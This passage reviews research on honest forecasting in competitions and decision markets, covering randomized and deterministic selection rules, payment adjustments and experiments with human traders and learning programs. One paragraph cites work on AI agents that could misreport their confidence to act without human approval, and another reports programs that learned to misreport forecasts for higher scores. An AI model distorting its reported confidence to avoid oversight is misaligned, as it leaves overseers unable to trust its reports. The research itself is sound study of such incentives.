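These numbers of events are enough to guarantee the result, though fewer might be enough. With ten forecasters, I-ELF offers both exact honesty and the better guarantee. Multiplicative weights has the better guarantee only in larger competitions.

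Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest was much smaller than either method requires. Frongillo and colleagues say it had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 events, the number of possible pairings among 68 teams. But a 68-team knockout tournament has only 67 games, so Kaggle could score at most 67 forecasts from each entry. Under I-ELF, a perfect forecaster would have won 0.3 points on average.

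Multiplicative weights would also have been close to a uniform lottery. With the table's η = 0.0025, which keeps reports within 0.01 of beliefs, someone who scored an average of 0.1 more per event than a rival over 67 events would have been only 1.02 times as likely to win as that rival. Even η = 0.05, which could allow reports to differ from beliefs by up to 0.2, would have raised that ratio only to 1.4. A softmax rule that responds weakly to each forecast can still select sharply over a whole competition, but only if there are enough events for small advantages to add up.

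### An alternative without a lottery

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) know of no meaningful competition that has ever used either lottery. They think one reason is that organizers don't want to choose winners at random. Their paper, *WOMAC*, proposes a deterministic alternative of the same name (Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd). It compares each forecast with the average forecast of the other contestants who did best on the remaining events, instead of with the outcome.

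Suppose an event has a true probability of 5% but happens. The top-score rule penalizes a forecaster who said 6%, while WOMAC might compare that forecast with an average of 4%. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that forecasters benefit from exaggerating because outcomes are noisy. They prove that if organizers could score forecasts against the true probabilities, honesty would be an equilibrium under certain assumptions about how forecasters' errors are distributed.

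They have no such proof for WOMAC itself, which uses only an estimate of the true probabilities. Because WOMAC is deterministic, Witkowski and colleagues' theorem applies to it, so honesty can't be strictly best for every set of beliefs. Honesty might still be best for forecasters who are uncertain what the others will say.

The evidence for WOMAC so far concerns accuracy. In a 2023 contest with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions, forecasters' WOMAC scores on some questions predicted their performance on the others better than their ordinary scores did. The contestants weren't competing under WOMAC, so the data can't show whether it would have made their forecasts more honest.

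### Do forecasters become honest when there are many events?

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that having many events doesn't generally remove the incentive to exaggerate under the top-score rule, although defenders of the rule have argued that it does. A forecaster who is behind can benefit from extremizing, which means reporting probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than she believes. This lowers her expected score but makes it more variable, which can raise her chance of winning. A forecaster who is far ahead can instead benefit from hedging, which means reporting more moderate probabilities than she believes. This also lowers her expected score, but it makes an upset less likely.

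In their example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, which is always 10% or 90%, and her rivals know nothing and report 50%. If she is honest, she wins when more than 70% of the events turn out the more likely way. If she moves each forecast halfway towards 50%, reporting 30% or 70%, the threshold falls to 60%. With 12 events, this hedging raises her chance of winning from 97.4% to 99.6%.

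Monroe and colleagues prove that this incentive remains no matter how many events there are. With at least 32 events, hedging by 0.2 on every forecast is better for her than staying within about 0.04 of her beliefs, if her rivals are also nearly honest. But with 32 events, hedging only raises her chance of winning from 99.92% to 99.999%. The result therefore matters more to an organizer who wants to use the forecasts than to one who only wants to find the best forecaster. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that the top-score rule still usually picks the best forecaster, despite the distorted reports.

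They also identify a case where the top-score rule produces nearly honest forecasts. Each of two forecasters must be unsure what the other will report and must think her own chance of winning is between roughly 20% and 80%. Her uncertainty about the difference in their total scores then has the same effect as a soft rule. Her chance of winning rises almost in a straight line with her score on any one event, so she does best by reporting close to her belief. The largest distortion shrinks with the fourth root of the number of events, so halving it takes sixteen times as many events.

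But more events also make differences in skill easier to see, and eventually the weaker forecaster has no realistic chance of winning. Extra events therefore help only while the two remain closely matched. With more than two good forecasters, each has to beat the best of the others, and Monroe and colleagues expect this to encourage extremizing again.

They suggest that organizers reveal less on public leaderboards, since contestants who know they are far ahead or far behind have the most reason to distort their forecasts. They also propose dropping the low scorers and using a softmax rule among the rest. If the remaining forecasters are closely matched, their uncertainty about each other already encourages honesty, so the selector might be able to use a sharper rule than the 4η guarantee suggests.

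## Why do decision markets need some chance of choosing every option?

In a decision market, traders forecast the result of each option, and the selector uses the forecasts to choose one. Nobody learns what would have happened under the other options, so a trader loses nothing by making a false forecast about an option the selector will never choose. Giving every option some chance of being chosen makes every forecast testable. But traders have reason to be honest only if the selector also pays more for forecasts about options it is unlikely to choose.

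### How a trader can profit from a bad choice

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. The selector opens one market for each option, traders revise the forecasts in turn, and the selector chooses the option with the best final forecast. Bets on the other options are void. Each trader earns the score of her forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced. Under the quadratic score, a trader who moves a forecast from $y_0$ to her true belief $p$ expects to earn $(y_0 - p)^2$ if the selector chooses that option.

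*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) describes a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. A trader believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. If she reports this, the manager hires B, the market on A is void, and she earns nothing. If she raises A's forecast to 70% but lowers B's to 69%, the manager hires A and she expects to earn 0.01. She loses nothing by lying about B, because the market on B is now void.

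A trader can even profit by promoting an option she thinks the market overrates. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance, but a trader believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports honestly, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing. If she reports 1/3 for solar but says that wind has no chance, the company builds the solar plant, and she is paid for predicting that it would probably fail.

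A single expert can gain by misreporting when some options are easier to predict than others. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) recounts an example from Othman and Sandholm, who first analysed these incentives in 2010. One option has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecast earns 0.75 on average for the first option and 0.81 for the second, because the second option's outcome is easier to predict. The expert therefore gains by understating the first option's chance of success so that the second is chosen.

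### Why every option needs a chance

Chen and colleagues prove that a selector can make honest forecasts strictly best for traders if and only if the decision rule has full support, meaning that every option has some chance of being chosen whatever the final forecasts are. To see why full support is necessary, suppose the selector will never choose option K, and take two traders who disagree only about K. Both expect the same pay from any given report, because their pay never depends on what would happen under K. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can't be honest for both because their beliefs about K differ.

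To show that full support is sufficient, they construct a payment that works. If the selector chooses option $a$ with probability $d_a$, it divides the ordinary payment for that option by $d_a$. A trader's expected pay is then

$$\sum_a d_a \times \frac{1}{d_a} \times (\text{expected gain in score on } a) = \sum_a (\text{expected gain in score on } a)$$

The probabilities cancel, so she expects to earn as much as if the selector tested every option. She can't gain by changing which option the selector is likely to choose.

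The table applies this to the hiring example. For random choice with ordinary payments, it assumes that the lie raises A's chance from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Rule and payment | Honest report | B pushed to 69% |
|---|---|---|
| Best forecast wins, ordinary payments | 0 | 0.01 |
| Random choice, ordinary payments | 0.001 | 0.0078 |
| Random choice, payments divided by the chance | 0.01 | −0.0021 |

In the last row, the trader earns 0.01 for correcting A's forecast whether or not she lies about B, and the lie costs her 0.11², or 0.0121, whatever the probabilities are. In the middle row, the manager will probably hire A after the lie, so the trader usually collects her reward on A and has only a 10% chance of losing anything on the lie.

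Random choice with ordinary payments therefore isn't enough, although a very soft rule keeps lies small. Suppose the manager applies the softmax rule to the two forecasts, written as numbers between 0 and 1. At β = 1, the trader's best reports are 70.3% for A and 79.8% for B. At β = 5, they are 71.5% and 79.0%. At β = 20, her best report for B is 0%, because the manager will then hire B less than once in a million times. The rule gives both candidates some chance of being hired in all three cases. With the divided payments, her best reports are 70% and 80% at every β.

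Chen and colleagues compare the selector to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If the assistant is more likely to grade some questions, students will neglect the others. Dividing each mark by the chance of grading that question gives students the same expected grade as full marking. By contrast, every event in a forecasting competition has an outcome, so the lottery in ELF doesn't determine which forecasts can be checked.

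Dividing the payments also corrects a bias in the forecasts. Suppose a company earns 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, which are equally likely, and a new headquarters would always reduce earnings by 5. If the traders' combined information makes the company 90% likely to build in good times and 10% likely in bad times, earnings average 90 when it builds and 55 when it doesn't. Under ordinary payments, those averages are the best forecasts, so building seems to raise earnings by 35. The divided payments give extra weight to the rare cases, such as building in bad times, so the best forecasts become 70 with the building and 75 without it.

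### What it costs to choose an option rarely

A selector would like to choose the best option almost every time and the others only often enough to keep traders honest. In theory, the chance of choosing a worse option can be arbitrarily small, but the payments become very large as that chance shrinks. The table shows what the trader receives for moving A's forecast from 60% to 70%.

| Chance that the manager hires A | Pay if A is on time | Pay if A is late | Expected pay |
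|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | −0.26 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.70 | −1.30 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 7 | −13 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 70 | −130 | 0.01 |

The selector faces the same problem. Chen and colleagues prove that its worst-case loss has no limit if some option's chance of being chosen can come arbitrarily close to zero. For a selector with a fixed budget, they propose giving each option the smallest chance at which the selector could still afford the largest possible payment, and giving the remaining probability to the best option.

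For example, suppose the forecasts for both developers start at 50% and end at 70% for A and 80% for B, and a full point of score is worth \$1,000. Before dividing by the chance of hiring each developer, the largest payments are \$160 for A and \$210 for B. A manager with a budget of \$4,000 must hire A at least 4% of the time, while one with \$16,000 can reduce this to 1%. A manager with less than \$370 can't afford any rule. If the final forecasts are right, the expected payment is \$130 in every case, so almost all of the budget is needed only for unlikely outcomes.

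Hiring A 4% of the time lowers the chance of finishing on time by only 0.4 percentage points, but the loss would be much larger if one of the options were a disaster. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. Hudson adds that training a machine learning system this way would take a great deal of data if some actions are very rare.

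Even when the options are similar, the selector has a reason to break its promise. Once the forecasts are in, the manager would rather hire B for certain. Chen and colleagues concede that hiring a slower developer at random "is simply not credible behavior". A selector who has promised to put less weight on a gameable score faces the same temptation. Traders don't need to know the probabilities in advance, so the promise can be fairly loose. They only need to trust that every option will have some chance of being chosen and that the selector will divide the payments correctly. An independently run public draw could help build that trust.

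### Bets that tie up money

In 2026, critics of decision markets also objected that rarely executed bets tie up too much capital. In the hiring example, if the manager hires A 1% of the time, the trader has to set aside 13 to cover her possible loss. At an annual interest rate of 4%, doing so for one month costs her about 0.043, more than four times her expected gain. Unless the market's error is large, she would do better not to correct the forecast.

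The problem is worse if the payments aren't divided. Suppose the selector flips a coin between two contractors in 1% of cases and usually follows the forecasts in the other 99%, and bets count only in the coin-flip cases. A contractor who overbids to raise its own forecast loses money on those bets only when the coin picks it, which happens 0.5% of the time. Traders who want to correct the forecast must tie up similar amounts of money for a profit that is just as rare.

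One proposed remedy is a lottery claim that pays out only if the relevant bet takes effect. Instead of setting aside 13 to cover her largest loss, the trader could buy a claim that pays 13 if the manager hires A. The fair price is 0.13. Her expected gain is still 0.01, but she ties up a hundredth as much money. The seller could spread its risk over many markets whose bets rarely take effect together.

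Even with this remedy, the trader loses the price of the claim 99% of the time. The seller has little room for profit, because a fee above about 8% of that price would use up the trader's expected gain. The claims should be most useful where forecasts are badly wrong or where the seller has many independent markets to cover.

An earlier design, from Wang and Pfeiffer's *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), has a similar effect. Traders buy securities that pay only if the selector takes a given option and a given outcome follows. The payout is 1 divided by the option's chance of being chosen, so at 1% a security bought for 0.60 could pay 100. Traders can lose only what they spend, but they lose everything spent on options not taken. Whoever runs the market bears the large losses, which have no limit fixed in advance because traders can buy any number of securities. Wang and Pfeiffer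 suggest that outside insurers could take over this risk for a fee by selling what is in effect a lottery.

### When traders may still lie

The honesty result applies to one forecast at a time. A trader who can return to the market might push a forecast the wrong way, wait for others to follow, and then earn money by correcting it. Ordinary prediction markets have this weakness too, although under some conditions their prices still end up reflecting everything the traders know. Chen and colleagues extend that result to decision markets in which information about one option reveals nothing about the others. They leave open the more realistic case, in which information about one option does reveal something about the others.

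The result also assumes that traders care only about their average pay. A trader who dislikes risk would hesitate to risk losing 13 for an expected gain of 0.01, and might move A's forecast only part of the way to 70%. Making the rule sharper therefore weakens her incentive to share what she knows, even though her expected pay stays the same.

The most serious limit is that traders must have no outside stake in the decision. Suppose the trader is A's business partner and gains 1 if the manager hires A. With divided payments, overstating A's chance by $x$ costs her $x^2$ on average. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, it also raises A's chance of being hired by about $x/4$. She therefore gains most by exaggerating by about 12 percentage points. A softer rule, with a smaller β, would reduce the exaggeration in proportion to β, and paying ten times as much for accuracy would cut it to about one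 point. Other traders could also profit by correcting her forecast.

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse a similar conflict in AI agents that report their confidence before acting and benefit from acting without human approval. They note that randomizing the choice and dividing the payments can't fix the incentive when the stake is the agent's own, because the selector doesn't control that stake. Boutilier, whose work Chen and colleagues describe, instead compensates an expert for any loss when the selector takes a less favoured option, which requires the selector to know the size of that loss.

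Outside stakes matter in practice because other traders may be slow to correct a manipulated price. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) cites work by Rasooly and Rozzi in which manipulated prices persisted for 60 days in prediction markets, especially those with few traders and little trading.

### Ways to choose the best option every time

A selector who refuses to randomize can ask for a recommendation instead of a full set of forecasts. Othman and Sandholm showed that this can work with one expert when each option either succeeds or fails. For instance, the manager could ask the expert to name a developer and report that developer's chance $r$ of finishing on time. The manager pays $2r - r^2$ if the developer is on time and charges $r^2$ if not. An expert who believes the chance is $p$ does best to report $r = p$ and expects to earn $p^2$. If the expert believes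 the chance is 0.8 for B and 0.7 for A, recommending B earns 0.64 on average and recommending A earns 0.49, so the expert wants the manager to hire the better developer.

*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) shows that every payment scheme of this kind amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. In the example, reporting $r$ is the same as paying a total of $r^2$ for $2r$ shares that each pay 1 if the project is on time. Each additional share costs more than the last, and the expert stops buying when the price reaches 0.8, which reveals B's chance.

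Paying experts in shares loses much of the information that a decision market is meant to collect. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the selector can strictly reward honesty only about which option is best and how much it is worth on average. Any reward for predicting other details, such as the spread of possible results, would encourage experts to recommend options that are easy to predict. With several experts, none may bet against the project, because anyone who profits from failure has a reason to recommend a bad project. The scheme also can't pay experts according to how much they change the selector's mind, so some experts with nothing useful to add still expect to be paid. As Hudson notes, the selector must also be able to value every outcome, which is often difficult.

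Another approach is to score forecasts against something the selector will observe whatever it chooses. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) considers a company with two possible products and some private evidence about them, such as a test result. Experts forecast this evidence, and the company scores their forecasts before choosing the product that looks best, so the choice doesn't affect the experts' pay. If the company has no evidence, it can give one adviser a share of the profit and have the other experts forecast what the adviser knows.

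Noisy evidence weakens the incentive. In the simulations, each piece of evidence is right two-thirds of the time. An expert who raises a product's chance of success from 60% to 70% should therefore raise the forecast of the evidence only from 53.3% to 56.7%. The expected reward is a ninth of what it would be for forecasting success directly, although the selector could make up for this with larger payments. The method also requires the company's evidence to be independent of the experts' evidence, given the product's true prospects. The experts must not learn the company's evidence in advance or collude with the adviser.

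Hudson proposes that two or more forecasters compete, with each one's score reduced by the average score of the others. The selector chooses the option that received the most favourable forecast from any of them. Because scores are relative, and an easily predicted option raises everyone's accuracy equally, no forecaster gains by steering the selector towards it. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the selector chooses the best option and all the forecasts for that option are honest.

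The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Without that assumption, a forecaster can again gain by misreporting. Suppose she believes that A has a 75% chance and B has 80%, while her only rival reports 60% and 80%. If she reports honestly, the manager hires B and both forecasters score zero. If she claims 81% for A, the manager hires A, and she expects to score about 0.019 because her forecast is closer than her rival's to the 75% she believes. Hudson's method therefore suits forecasters who know nearly the same things, but decision markets are most useful when people hold different information.

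## What happened when decision rules were tested in experiments?

In experiments, traders with no stake in the decision lied much less than they profitably could have. A hard rule, which always follows the best forecast, still made forecasts somewhat less accurate. It is unclear whether a soft rule fixes this. The largest experiment apparently didn't divide payments by the chance of selection, which the theory requires, and smaller studies that did found no clear overall difference between hard and soft rules.

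### One trader who knows the answer

In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) had 398 workers on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk trade in markets on two urns. One urn held 68 black balls out of 100 and the other 32. An automated selector's goal was to draw a black ball, and each urn's price served as a forecast of the chance of drawing one from it. Each worker knew exactly what both urns contained and traded alone against a program that always offered to buy and sell.

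The incentive to lie came from the starting prices. Suppose both urns' prices start at 60%. The better urn's price is nearly right, so correcting it to 68% earns little. Correcting the worse urn's price to 32% earns almost twelve times as much on average, but only if the selector draws from that urn. Under a hard rule, as in the hiring example, the trader therefore does best by correcting the worse urn's price and pushing the better urn's price below it. The selector then draws from the worse urn, and the false bets on the better urn are void.

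Each worker traded for eight rounds under one of four rules:

- The selector draws from both urns, so there is no decision to influence.
- The selector flips a coin.
- The selector applies a softmax rule to the two prices.
- The selector always draws from the urn with the higher price.

About half the rounds gave traders a reason to lie under the hard rule. In those rounds, the two prices together were off by about 33 points when the selector drew from both urns. The hard rule added 5.7 points to this error and the soft rule added 5.8. The paper marks both increases as significant at the 1% level, but its standard errors imply p-values closer to 2% or 3%. In the other rounds, the rules made no detectable difference, which suggests that some traders were responding to the incentive and not just confused by the rules.

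The table covers all rounds. The last column follows from the contents of the urns.

| Rule | Prices favoured the wrong urn | Selector chose the wrong urn | Chance of a black ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from both | 17.4% | – | – |
| Coin flip | 18.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Soft rule | 21.5% | 40.2% | 53.5% |
| Hard rule | 21.8% | 21.8% | 60.2% |

Most traders didn't exploit the hard rule. In the rounds with a reason to lie, a trader who cared only about money would have made the prices favour the wrong urn every time. According to the paper's regression, traders did so about 27% of the time, compared with about 19% when there was no decision to influence. The researchers had made it easy to see that lying was profitable. They excluded nearly half of the potential participants for failing a test on the rules, and the trading screen displayed the expected payout in each market. Lying earned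 about five times as much as honesty on average. The researchers report that they also felt tempted to trade honestly during trial runs, because the habit of moving a price towards one's own estimate is so strong.

### What the soft rule cost

The soft rule's random choices did far more damage than traders' lies. The figures imply that the rule chose the higher-priced urn only about two-thirds of the time. With two options, a rule that picks the favoured one with probability $q$ keeps a fraction $2q-1$ of the forecasts' advantage over a coin flip, or only about a third in this case.

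Preventing every lie would not have made up for this. If prices under the soft rule had been as accurate as when the selector drew from both urns, the selector would still have chosen the wrong urn about 39% of the time. Even with prices that accurate, a soft rule would have had to choose the higher-priced urn at least 93% of the time to do better than the hard rule.

Teschner and colleagues conclude that random choice doesn't reduce manipulation, contrary to theory. But in theory, honesty is the best strategy only if the selector also divides payments by the chance of selection, and their paper describes no such adjustment. They say the colour of the ball determined the payment for the chosen urn, and bets on the other urn were void.

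With ordinary payments, theory predicts some lying under a soft rule too. In the example where both prices start at 60%, a trader facing a softmax rule with β = 2, about as soft as the one in the experiment, does best by reporting about 66% for the better urn and 36% for the worse one. These lies are much smaller than the best lie under the hard rule, so it is still surprising that the errors were similar under the two rules. One possible reason is that participants didn't know how soft the rule was. The paper says they didn't know the risk it posed to a manipulator, so they may have treated it as almost a hard rule.

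The experiment therefore doesn't test the main theoretical remedy, but it does show that a selector who chooses at random to prevent a fairly small amount of lying can lose a lot.

### A second trader

In a second experiment, 186 workers traded in pairs, and both traders in each pair knew what the urns contained. A second trader makes lying risky. If one trader pushes the better urn's price down to 31%, the other can profit by buying it back up. The selector then draws from the better urn, and the first trader loses money on the false bets. In the 60% example, this lie pays only if the chance of a reversal is below about a third. The screen showed a clock, so traders could still avoid a reversal by waiting until the last moment.

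The researchers compared only the hard rule and the coin flip. In rounds with a reason to lie, the total price error was 0.6 points lower under the hard rule. They concluded that the second trader eliminated manipulation.

The data are too imprecise to establish that. The standard error was 5.0 points, so the results are compatible with the hard rule adding as much as nine points of error. With one trader, the same two rules differed by 7.8 points, and the experiment would have needed about three times as many pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. The experiment also can't show whether a soft rule helps when there are several traders, because no pairs traded under one.

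Last-minute manipulation does happen in other markets. Teschner and colleagues describe the American Civics Exchange, a market on political events that froze trading once a month and awarded prizes based on prices at that point. Traders manipulated prices just before the deadline, too late for anyone to respond, so the exchange switched to a random, unannounced closing time. Unlike a soft decision rule, a random closing time doesn't require the selector to choose a worse option.

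### Traders who each hold one clue

Decision markets are meant to combine information from many people, but the workers on Mechanical Turk already knew the answer. *An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets* (ElKashef, 2023) gave each trader only one clue. At the University of Auckland, 96 people traded in groups of four. There were two urns, each equally likely to be red (eight red balls and two blue) or blue (eight blue balls and two red). Two members of each group each saw one ball from the first urn, and the other two each saw one from the second.

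If the traders combined their clues correctly, the price for an urn being red would be 94% after two red balls, 50% after one of each colour and 6% after two blue balls. The price error is how far the actual price was from the correct one.

ElKashef compared three rules, with 32 people trading under each. In the plain prediction market, traders learned both urns' types and were paid for correct contracts on both. Under the hard rule, they learned only the type of the urn with the higher price for being red. Under the soft rule, they learned that urn's type 75% of the time and the other urn's type 25% of the time. A correct contract under the soft rule paid \$1 divided by the urn's chance of selection, which came to \$1.33 for the higher-priced urn and \$4 for the other.

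The average error was 19.8 percentage points in the plain market. The hard rule added 5.4 points, which was statistically significant, and the soft rule added 2.6 points, which was not. The 2.8-point difference between the two rules was not significant either, so the soft rule's smaller average error doesn't establish that it is better.

The comparison may understate the benefit of the soft rule. Before the main experiment, everyone traded in the same simple prediction market on a single urn, and the people who later used the soft rule were 3.4 points less accurate than those who later used the plain market. That difference could be due to chance, but if the same gap persisted in the main experiment, it would account for all the extra error under the soft rule.

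### When a hard rule hides bad news

The difference between the rules was clearest when both balls from an urn were blue. The table shows average final prices for an urn being red.

| Balls from the urn | Correct price | Plain market | Soft rule | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two blue | 5.9% | 18.5% | 28.7% | 36.4% |
| One of each | 50.0% | 50.1% | 55.4% | 63.4% |
| Two red | 94.1% | 81.6% | 73.6% | 75.1% |

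ElKashef suggests that traders under the hard rule avoided betting that an urn was blue because such bets would make the selector less likely to reveal the urn. A trader who sees a blue ball has useful information, but betting on blue lowers the urn's price, and the bet may then become void. So a hard rule may discourage traders from reporting bad news, even if nobody is trying to promote a worse option.

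The soft rule with divided payments should correct this. After two blue balls, the price error was 8.2 points smaller under the soft rule than under the hard one, a difference significant at the 5% level. The error was still 9.7 points larger than in the plain market. Some traders may have disliked the risk of an unlikely payment or found the rule hard to understand.

This result needs a larger test because it comes from 120 of the 384 markets and is one of several comparisons. The analysis also treats the markets as independent, although they came from only twelve sessions of eight people, each of whom traded repeatedly. The real uncertainty is therefore probably larger than reported.

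Even if the soft rule does produce better forecasts, a 75/25 rule loses half of their advantage over a coin flip. If the clues were combined perfectly, a selector who wanted a red urn would find one about 70% of the time under the hard rule and 60% under the 75/25 rule.

An earlier experiment, reported in Forsell's *Experimental testing of old and new hypotheses in economics* (2016), also found little difference between rules. It compared a prediction market with two decision markets, one using a stochastic rule with proper incentives and the other a deterministic rule. As ElKashef describes the design, groups of six people traded five contracts, each covering a different range of values for an unknown number. Both decision markets were less accurate than the prediction market, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Forsell thinks the decision markets probably did worse because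 of their complexity. If people struggle to understand a market, they may not notice whether its incentives are right. ElKashef used simpler contracts and practice rounds partly in response to this experiment.

### Programs that learn to trade

Computer simulations can show what traders might learn over many more rounds. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) trained simple programs to forecast the types of two urns. Each program saw one ball and revised the previous forecast. It then adjusted its method in small steps to earn a higher score.

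The soft rule in these simulations chose the favoured urn 90% of the time and divided the scores by the chance of selection. Groups of 3, 5, 9 and 15 programs all learned to make highly accurate forecasts and did as well as a single program that saw all the balls. The drawback was that the selector still chose the less promising urn 10% of the time.

Under the hard rule, a program trading alone sometimes learned to misreport. After drawing a red ball from one urn, it reported that urn's chances accurately but understated the other's. This made the selector more likely to choose the urn the program had drawn from, where the program could score higher. Yet most programs learned to report accurately, even though misreporting would have raised their scores.

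Wang and Pfeiffer explain that a lie too small to change the decision only lowers the program's score, so a program that learns in small steps may never discover the larger lie that would raise it. Human traders could face the same difficulty. In the example with both prices at 60%, pushing the better urn's price down to 50% loses money, while pushing it down to 31% makes money, so a trader who tried only small lies would conclude that lying doesn't work.

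The distortion was different when three programs traded in sequence under the hard rule. The first program overstated the chances of both urns, and the other two corrected its forecasts. The final forecasts were about as accurate as under the soft rule, but the first program earned much more than the others.

A program can score better by overstating the chance that each urn is red, because later information affects which urn the selector reveals. Suppose each urn has a 50% chance of being red, and one more program will draw a ball from one of them. In these simulations, a red ball raises that urn's chance to two-thirds, and the selector chooses it. A blue ball lowers the chance to one-third, and the selector chooses the other urn, which still has a 50% chance. The chosen urn is therefore red about 58% of the time. The first program's score counts only for the chosen urn, so forecasting 58%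 for both is better than forecasting 50%. Ordinary payments caused the same kind of bias in the headquarters example.

### Why the results differ

The number of traders alone doesn't explain the results. Teschner and colleagues detected no manipulation under the hard rule with two traders, but in ElKashef's experiment the hard rule increased errors even with four. An important difference is what the traders knew. A trader who knows the contents of both urns can recognize a false price and profit by correcting it, but one who has seen a single ball can't easily tell whether a surprising price reflects a lie, a mistake or someone else's information. Real decision markets are closer to the second case, so one extra trader may not be enough to prevent manipulation in them.

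Experience could also matter, but none of the experiments with people lasted long enough to show how much. Participants in both urn experiments traded for eight rounds under their assigned rule. With one trader per market, prices favoured the wrong urn more often in later rounds where a trader could gain by lying. The increase was no greater under the hard and soft rules than under the others, so it isn't good evidence that people were learning to manipulate. Teschner and colleagues argue that most participants in company markets would know more about their field than about trading, but they concede that manipulation happens "at the margin, not on the average", so a few skilled traders could matter even if most people are honest.

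Small samples make the comparison between rules harder to interpret. An 80% chance of detecting the 2.8-point difference between ElKashef's hard and soft rules would require about four times as many markets, even if every market were independent.

The most useful missing test is of a much sharper rule with properly adjusted payments. Under Chen and colleagues' payment scheme, a selector could choose the favoured urn 95% of the time and, when it chooses the other urn, pay twenty times the usual amount for forecasts about that urn. This would keep 90% of the forecasts' advantage over a coin flip, compared with 50% under ElKashef's rule. It is unclear whether people would trade honestly for such rare payments, but an experiment could test this by varying the rule's sharpness while keeping the traders' information the same.

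### A decision market for choosing studies

One real decision market has used a fairly sharp rule with adjusted payments. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) had 162 social scientists trade on whether the results of 41 published experiments would hold up if repeated. Each trader received \$50 to invest, and together they made 4,412 trades.

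The researchers promised to repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 chosen at random from the remaining 17. Each of those 17 had a 2/17 chance of selection, so its contracts paid 8.5 times as much if the researchers chose it.

Ten of the 12 studies with the highest prices replicated, compared with four of the 12 with the lowest. Holzmeister and colleagues call this suggestive evidence that the prices were informative, because they reserve stronger language for results that pass a stricter statistical test.

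Choosing studies at random did little harm here because repeating a study from the middle of the list is still useful. A company that hired the wrong developer or built the wrong plant because of the same 2/17 chance would lose much more. The project shows that organizers can run such a market with real traders, but it used only one rule, so it can't show whether the random choices or larger payments made anyone more honest.

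### Traders who want a particular decision

None of these comparisons of decision rules gave traders a reason to care which option the selector chose. The results are therefore weak evidence about markets where some traders are employees whose jobs depend on the decision, or companies that would win a contract.

Experiments on manipulation by people with outside stakes have had mixed results. Teschner and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Hanson, Oprea and Porter in which manipulators failed to make prices less accurate, and a 2013 study by Deck, Lin and Porter in which manipulators misled people who relied on the market. In another 2013 experiment, Gimpel and Teschner found manipulation in decision markets where traders had an outside reason to influence the choice.

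The existing experiments can't confirm the prediction that a trader who gains when the selector chooses the worse urn would exaggerate less under a softer rule. A direct test could pay one trader a bonus for that choice and vary the sharpness of the rule, the size of the payments for accuracy and the number of other traders.

Language models could make such tests cheaper, but they aren't a reliable substitute for human traders, who might respond very differently to a decision rule. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), people's errors in forecasting the current price ranged from −84 to 92, while one model's errors stayed between −4 and 4. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) studies language models as traders in prediction markets, where prices don't determine a decision.
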